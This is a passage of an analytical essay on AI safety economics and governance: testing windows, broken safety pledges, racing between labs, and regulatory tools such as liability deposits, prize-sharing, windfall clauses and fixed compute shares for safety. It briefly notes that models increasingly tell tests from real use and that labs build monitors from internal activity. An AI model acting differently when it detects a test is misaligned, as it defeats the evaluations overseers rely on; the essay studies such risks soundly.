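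Suppose testers find a dangerous ability at a constant hazard rate, after two months on average. They would have a 95 percent chance of finding it in six months of testing and an 11 percent chance in one week. The company's reply would therefore have to mean that testers now work about 26 times as fast, so that they do as well in a week as they used to in six months. Automation could perhaps make that possible for tests that people already know how to write, but it would help less with dangers nobody has thought of.

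OpenAI also made an unusually clear promise of resources in July 2023, when it set up a "Superalignment" team to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. It pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had already secured to this work. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the company had a lot more to do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a Fortune report that OpenAI never provided the promised share.

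Even if OpenAI had kept its promise to give safety 20 percent of its 2023 computing power, safety's share would have shrunk as the total grew. If the total doubled every year, that amount would be just over 1 percent of it four years later. The broken pledge is still better evidence of neglect than most budget figures, because OpenAI itself had said how much the work needed. OpenAI broke it while confidence in AGI was rising, so doubt about feasibility is an unlikely cause.

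Other safety work grew over the same period. Google DeepMind reported that its main AGI safety team grew 39 percent in 2023 and another 37 percent in the first part of 2024. Britain committed an initial £100 million in 2023 to the body that became its AI Security Institute. That was more than the nonprofit 80,000 Hours had estimated for worldwide spending three years earlier. The United States also set up an institute. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists these two institutes alongside METR, Apollo Research and other outside groups that test AI companies' models. Almost none of this capacity existed before ChatGPT was released.

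Companies have also added safeguards when tests raised concerns. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Twelve companies published or updated plans for managing severe risks that year. The plans are mostly voluntary, and testing has become less reliable because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

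Total effort on safety has risen since 2022, so competition hasn't simply replaced safety work with speed. But the effort per new model, or per dollar of investment, has probably fallen.

### What companies would do about a careless rival

The companies' safety plans show how competition can loosen a commitment. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause allowing it to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 contained a similar exception. Anthropic reasoned that it would add little to a danger a rival had already created.

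In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee in advance that its protections were adequate. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were moving ahead quickly.

A month earlier, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, the heads of two leading laboratories had said they would rather go slower. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and he said, "I think so." Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, said he would prefer that and thought it would be better for the world, but added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin* opens with these remarks and interprets them as a sign that each firm wants to slow down only if its rivals do.

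A company gives up nothing by making such a statement, and it can safely offer to stop if it expects nobody to accept. Still, the statements are consistent with both companies' policies on rivals, and they make it hard to argue that the companies' leaders are racing because they see no danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that countries are yet in a full race to AGI, and argue that if one country starts racing, others become more likely to do so. If companies behave the same way, each safety plan that allows for a careless rival gives other companies another reason to prepare for one.

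### Departures and shorter research plans

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported his resignation and the view of Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Hubinger personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at above 10 percent, but considered current models low-risk. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left OpenAI and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary.

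People who resign in protest aren't representative of employees, and outsiders can't check most of what they describe. But Robinson's job gave him a good view of how OpenAI made safety decisions, and Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, also thinks the danger is large. They and their critics disagree mostly about whether the companies are doing enough in the time available.

Researchers have started to plan around that shortage of time. In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, shifted from trying to explain neural networks completely to safety work that could be useful within 18 months. Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that the team made the change because a complete explanation had proved difficult, while translating a model's internal activity into text was going well enough that Anthropic had begun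 to build monitors on it. The team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

This is the clearest case in AI of a shrinking warning window changing what safety researchers do. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, a project that needs five years will finish too late, so dropping it is sensible. But then nobody may do the deep, slow work that Ord thought should start early. The team also had a scientific reason for the change, so the shortage of time may not have been decisive.

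Lifland and colleagues say that companies are not on track to align an AI that can replace their researchers. They call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They think the lead time for alignment is already longer than the warning window, which is what the third claim predicts, but no one has measured that lead time.

### Will there ever be a fire alarm?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, used a 1968 psychology experiment in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. Bibb Latané and John Darley had let smoke into a room where people were filling in questionnaires. Three quarters of those who were alone reported the smoke, but only one in ten did when they sat with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm not only tells people about a fire but also lets each person know that everyone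 else knows, so nobody feels foolish for leaving.

Yudkowsky predicted that AGI would have no such alarm. There would be signs, but "the smoke under the door is always going to be arguable". He pointed out that even inventors can misjudge how close they are. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that people wouldn't fly for fifty years, and he flew two years later. Experts also judge what is possible by how hard it is with today's tools, but the people who make the breakthrough will have better ones. Yudkowsky concluded that people who waited for general agreement would wait too long, and that they should decide on the evidence already available.

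Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, disagreed in a 2021 essay, *Beyond fire alarms*. She doubted that people need an alarm before they act together, since many groups respond to danger after argument and gradual persuasion. Surveys, public statements and respected people speaking up can make concern less embarrassing.

Events since then have partly supported both of them. ChatGPT did some of what an alarm does, because people who had kept quiet about the dangers of AI could now discuss them without seeming odd. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers, along with Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and that November governments held their first summit on AI safety. As Grace expected, all this happened without proof that AGI was near.

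Agreement did not follow. When O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed researchers a year after that statement, hardly any named extinction as their main worry. Understanding AI, a newsletter, describes a conference in Berkeley where many participants expected superhuman AI soon, and contrasts them with sceptics who think AI is practically useless. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing and risk. The surveys predate the 2026 results, and a new one might find more agreement.

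Yudkowsky's argument is hard to test because a sceptic can dispute any sign until AGI exists. One way around this is to agree on the signs beforehand. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests two that should make planners abandon their slower scenarios: AI completing several-week software projects on its own, or AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. METR's November estimate is evidence about the second sign. Within weeks, it changed the minds of a group of specialists who had already been watching for that sign and believed it could happen.

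## What can keep safety work going while feasibility is in doubt?

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described a problem that scholars now call the Collingridge dilemma. It affects governments as well as developers. While a technology is young and easy to change, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

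Doubt about feasibility makes it harder to regulate a technology early, because a regulator can't be sure there will ever be anything to regulate. In a scramble, companies, investors and customers with something to lose appear within a few years, which makes late regulation harder too. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, gives cars as an example of late control, since countries put millions of polluting cars on the road before they started to clean them up.

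*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge did not think the dilemma was insurmountable. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews forty years of experience and finds that governments have done well when a technology was new but caused harm in a familiar way. For instance, a factory may use an unprecedented process but emit fumes whose chemistry is already understood. Tritium from fusion plants is a similar case. Governments have done worse with newly discovered kinds of harm and with broad, loosely defined capabilities, a description that fits advanced AI.

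### Making progress wait for safety

Drug trials and fusion licensing both require developers to complete safety steps before they can proceed. A developer that doubts its goal is feasible can abandon the project, but it can't continue without those steps, so the requirement works whatever the developer believes.

Safety requirements can discourage research if regulators demand all the safety work at the start. Suppose a goal has a 10 percent chance of being feasible and is worth 8 to the developer if it is. Research costs 0.3 and safety work costs 1. If the developer must do all the safety work first, it spends 1.3 for an expected return of 0.8, so it gives up. If it must do only a tenth of the safety work first, and the rest only if the goal proves feasible, its expected spending falls to 0.49 and the project goes ahead.

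Sequencing works only if developers must pass a checkpoint before the first dangerous use. Arizona had no such checkpoint for Uber's test cars, and nobody can impose one on a foreign spy agency with a quantum computer.

### Paying for early work with public money

Governments can pay for safety work that developers have little reason to do. In the earlier timing example, a public funder that counts everybody's losses should start when the chance of success reaches 4 percent, while a developer that bears a tenth of the harm would still wait. Governments sometimes do start early. The United States began its competition for post-quantum encryption standards when a large quantum computer was still a distant prospect.

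Public money corrects for harm that falls on other people, but it doesn't remove the doubt about feasibility. In this example, a public funder that put the chance of success at only 2 percent would still be right to wait. Somebody also has to put the finished standards into use, which is usually the expensive part.

### Promises that take effect later

A developer can promise to put specified safeguards in place once its system reaches a certain capability. Doubt makes such conditional commitments easy to obtain. If the safeguards would cost $100 million and the company sees a 5 percent chance of ever needing them, the promise costs it $5 million on average. But the company would have to pay the full $100 million after the doubt has gone, when rivals may be close and skipping the safeguards is most tempting.

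The safeguards also have to be ready in time. Gan tests this for a regulator that promises to keep the chance of catastrophe from an AI laboratory below about 5 percent a month and to delay no new capability by more than a year. Development takes 18 months at full speed, so the laboratory has at most 30 months. Without any safety research, the final model would exceed the risk limit 57 times over.

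If the laboratory put all its computing power into safety, it would need 17.2 months to learn enough, which fits within the 30 months. But if safety research is half as productive as Gan assumes, it would need more than 34 months, and no rule would let it keep both promises. Gan finds a plan that lets the laboratory keep both if productivity is at least 69 percent of the assumed level. The laboratory does only safety research for a year, then does the development it would have done at full speed. Its computing power has grown fourfold by then, so the development takes up a much smaller share. Customers get no service until month 30. No plan works if productivity is below 57 percent of the assumed level, and it is unknown whether any plan works between 57 and 69 percent.

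A regulator that relies on a conditional commitment is therefore also betting on how fast safety research will go.

Voluntary promises are also hard to enforce, because a company can release itself from them, as Anthropic did in February 2026. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, agreeing to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment and to have independent auditors assess their controls. Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that the accord sets no amount of computing power for safety research. Auditors can reveal a broken promise, but enforcement requires a court or regulator that can punish the company.

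### Making the first developer pay

In Tan's model, the size of a shared catastrophe drops out when a player compares leading with following. Tan proposes a liability, *L*, that only the leader would pay. Leading then beats following only if the value of a safe AGI is above

(*I* + (1 − π)*L*)/((1 − 2*S*)π),

where *I* is the cost of deploying, π is the chance that the AGI is safe and *S* is the follower's share of the prize.

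In the earlier example, *I* is 10, π is 0.8, the follower gets nothing and each player loses 100 in a catastrophe. Without liability, a player prefers to lead once the prize is worth more than 12.5. But if both players' losses are counted, deployment is worthwhile only when the prize is worth more than 62.5. A liability of 200 raises the player's threshold to 62.5 as well. Tan finds that, in general, the liability should be twice each player's loss from a catastrophe.

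A fine due after an existential catastrophe would not deter developers, because no one would be left to collect it. Tan therefore wants developers to deposit the money in advance and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not disaster follows. The deposit could be smaller than the formula implies, because under the formula the leader pays only if its AGI turns out to be unsafe. In the example, losing 40 for certain deters a player as much as a one-in-five chance of losing 200.

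Even so, Tan concedes that no company or state could post a deposit of twice the cost of global ruin. A smaller deposit still helps, particularly against disasters that people would survive. A liability of 50 raises the threshold in the example from 12.5 to 25. But a developer that expects victory to bring lasting dominance may treat the deposit as part of the cost of winning.

Ordinary liability has the same weakness, because a company that could pay for only a tenth of the harm it might cause has reason to act as though it would cause only a tenth as much.

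### Sharing the prize

Tan's other proposal is to make losing less costly. The follower's share that makes players wait until deployment is worthwhile for both of them is

(1 − π)*D*/(*I* + 2(1 − π)*D*),

where *D* is the cost of catastrophe to each player. In the example this is 40 percent. If the catastrophe were ten times worse, it would rise only to 49 percent, and at 50 percent nobody gains by going first. Prize-sharing therefore avoids the main limit of liability, because nobody has to be rich enough to pay for the damage. However, the winner has to give up almost half the prize after it has won, when it may be powerful enough to refuse.

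A windfall clause is a version of this idea in which companies pledge part of any enormous future profits to good causes. Bova and colleagues add it to Armstrong's race model. Each firm pledges a fraction τ of the prize and values donated money at 1 − *d* times money it keeps. Losing then matters less, because part of the prize goes to the same causes whoever wins. The firms behave as if the enmity between them had fallen from *e* to

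*e*(1 − τ)/(1 − τ*d*).

The table applies this to the race between two bitter rivals (*e* = 1, µ = 2) who know each other's capabilities. It assumes they value donated money 70 percent as much as money they keep. A firm's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and keeps everything.

| Share of the prize pledged | Risk of disaster | Average payoff to each firm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 0.29 |
| Half | 27% | 0.44 |
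| All | 0% | 0.70 |

Both firms do best by pledging to donate the entire prize if they win. Each gives up an even chance of keeping a prize that disaster may destroy, in exchange for the certainty that causes it likes will benefit. In this race, firms would gain from a full pledge as long as they valued a donated dollar at more than 29 percent of a dollar kept.

A company that thinks the goal is remote gives up little by signing a safety pledge, so a period of doubt is a good time to ask for one. Bova and colleagues find that firms rarely want to withdraw once they learn who is ahead, though the leader would often prefer a smaller pledge.

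The windfall clause in their model takes effect only if every competitor signs. Proof of feasibility may attract a newcomer that refuses, which would undo the agreement just as it starts to matter. A winner might also be able to defy the courts, as with Tan's proposal. The clause compensates nobody after a catastrophe, so it improves safety only by making a catastrophe less likely.

### Sharing knowledge and revealing progress

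A pact to share knowledge can also prevent a race. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models a pact in which the country that is behind agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The leader has a reason to keep its word because the follower can start racing again. Such a pact can therefore work where the leader could not credibly promise to pay the follower to stay out. It doesn't require perfect monitoring, but when the rewards for being ahead are high, it prevents a race only if the leader's advantage is neither too large nor too small.

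Doubt could make it easier for countries to agree to a pact that renounces a goal in return for shared discoveries, since a country gives up little by renouncing a goal it considers impossible. It would want better terms once somebody proved the goal feasible, so the shared discoveries would have to remain valuable even then.

Firms often have reason to hide a breakthrough, so compulsory disclosure of progress would give regulators and other outsiders more warning. It would also inform rivals, and the effect depends on how close they are. In Tan's analysis, reliable monitoring calms a race early on because the leader can see that nobody can overtake it soon. Near the end, the follower may learn from monitoring that it is about to lose, and may then deploy an unsafe system in a last attempt to win.

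Tan recommends combining monitoring with prize-sharing, so the follower has less to fear from losing. Developers could also report breakthroughs confidentially to a regulator, as Google did when it consulted the US government about its code-breaking estimate. That would warn the people who need to prepare without alarming competitors, as long as nobody leaked the news.

### Fixing safety's share in advance

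A laboratory that must use a fixed share of its computing power for safety work can still shrink its whole programme when it loses confidence in feasibility, but it can't cut safety work faster than the rest. It is hard to choose the share before anyone knows how much safety research helps.

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan starts with a laboratory that gives 50 percent of its computing power to capability research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers. A regulator may reduce the services customers receive by at most 11.5 percent of what they would have received during the 18 months of full-speed development. It must choose fixed shares of computing power that stay within this limit under each of 13 assumptions about how safety research works. For each assumption, Gan compares the risk under those shares with the lowest risk a fully informed regulator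 could have achieved. The regulator picks the shares that make the largest of these gaps as small as possible.

If customers can use all the computing power freed when development ends, the split is 50 percent for capability research, 14.5 percent for safety and 35.5 percent for customers.

| What turns out to be true | Risk of catastrophe at full speed | Risk with the fixed share | Extra risk from not knowing (percentage points) |
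|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research is as productive as expected | 75% | 58% | 0 |
| It is half as productive | 94% | 88% | 0 |
| It is a quarter as productive | 98% | 97% | 0 |
| It also speeds up capability research | 75% | 59% | 5.4 |

Misjudging productivity does no harm in the first three rows, partly because Gan fixes the limit on lost services. The regulator does as much safety work as that limit allows, and productivity changes only how much protection the work provides. A regulator that could also choose the limit would have more reason to find out how productive the research is. In the third row, even the best available share leaves a catastrophe almost certain.

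The larger mistake occurs when safety work also improves capabilities. Better models then arrive sooner, so customers lose less and an informed regulator could set a higher safety share. In the worst of the 13 cases, failing to anticipate this adds 5.9 points.

Starting with a larger share of computing power in safety and reducing it later can lower the risk more than keeping the share constant. Gan finds that a laboratory could start with more than a third of its computing power in safety and cut that to 5 percent by the time it is halfway to the final capability. Customers would lose no more than under the best constant share, but the risk would be 51 percent instead of 58.

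Rules that protect safety work can backfire if they also restrict capability research. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan examines minimum shares for customers and safety that stretch development from 18 months to 30. If safety research achieves nothing, these minimums raise the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the laboratory spends longer running dangerous models.

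Regulators would also need to know what counts as safety work. Anthropic estimated that about 6 percent of its research computing went to safety in one week of 2026, but Gan notes that the estimate relied on rough labels. A company with a quota to meet would have a reason to label borderline work as safety.

### Objections to acting early

Much early safety work will prepare for machines that nobody ever builds. If a government prepares for ten goals that each have a 10 percent chance of being feasible, it should expect to waste nine of the ten programmes. By the earlier timing rule, the work is still worthwhile if the harm is more than 18 times the cost and a late start has a 50 percent chance of failing. If the harm is smaller than that, the objection about waste is correct, and the government should pay only for cheap preparation such as training specialists. Some of the work turns out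 to have another use, as post-quantum encryption did when AI exposed flaws in older systems, but nobody can rely on that happening.

Early rules may also fit the wrong design. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025) describes a similar worry about ethical advice, which can come so early that it is "too speculative to be reliable". Collingridge's answer was to favour decisions that people can easily correct. He recommended keeping several technical options open and limiting how much society depends on any one of them. By the same logic, regulators can set a limit on harm and let developers decide how to stay within it.

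*Both eyes open* (2023) models a flexible form of regulation, the regulatory market, in which governments set targets and private regulators check whether companies meet them. In the model, this market balances risk reduction against overregulation much better under uncertainty than direct government regulation does. However, flexible rules are easy to weaken as well as to correct, and developers will press hardest for weaker rules when the prize is close.

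Safety rules can also protect established companies from new competitors. A rich company can post a large deposit or run a long series of tests, while a startup may have to give up. Society could then miss out on the invention, since startups sometimes persist with a feasible goal after better-informed firms have left. Regulators can reduce the problem by basing requirements on how dangerous a system is, charging in proportion to a company's size and opening public test facilities to everyone.

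This objection has no complete answer, because extra competitors usually make Armstrong's race more dangerous, and a rule may improve safety partly by keeping some of them out. But waiting can also favour established companies. If a government writes its rules only after the technology is in wide use, the companies already selling it will have the most money and the strongest motive to shape those rules.
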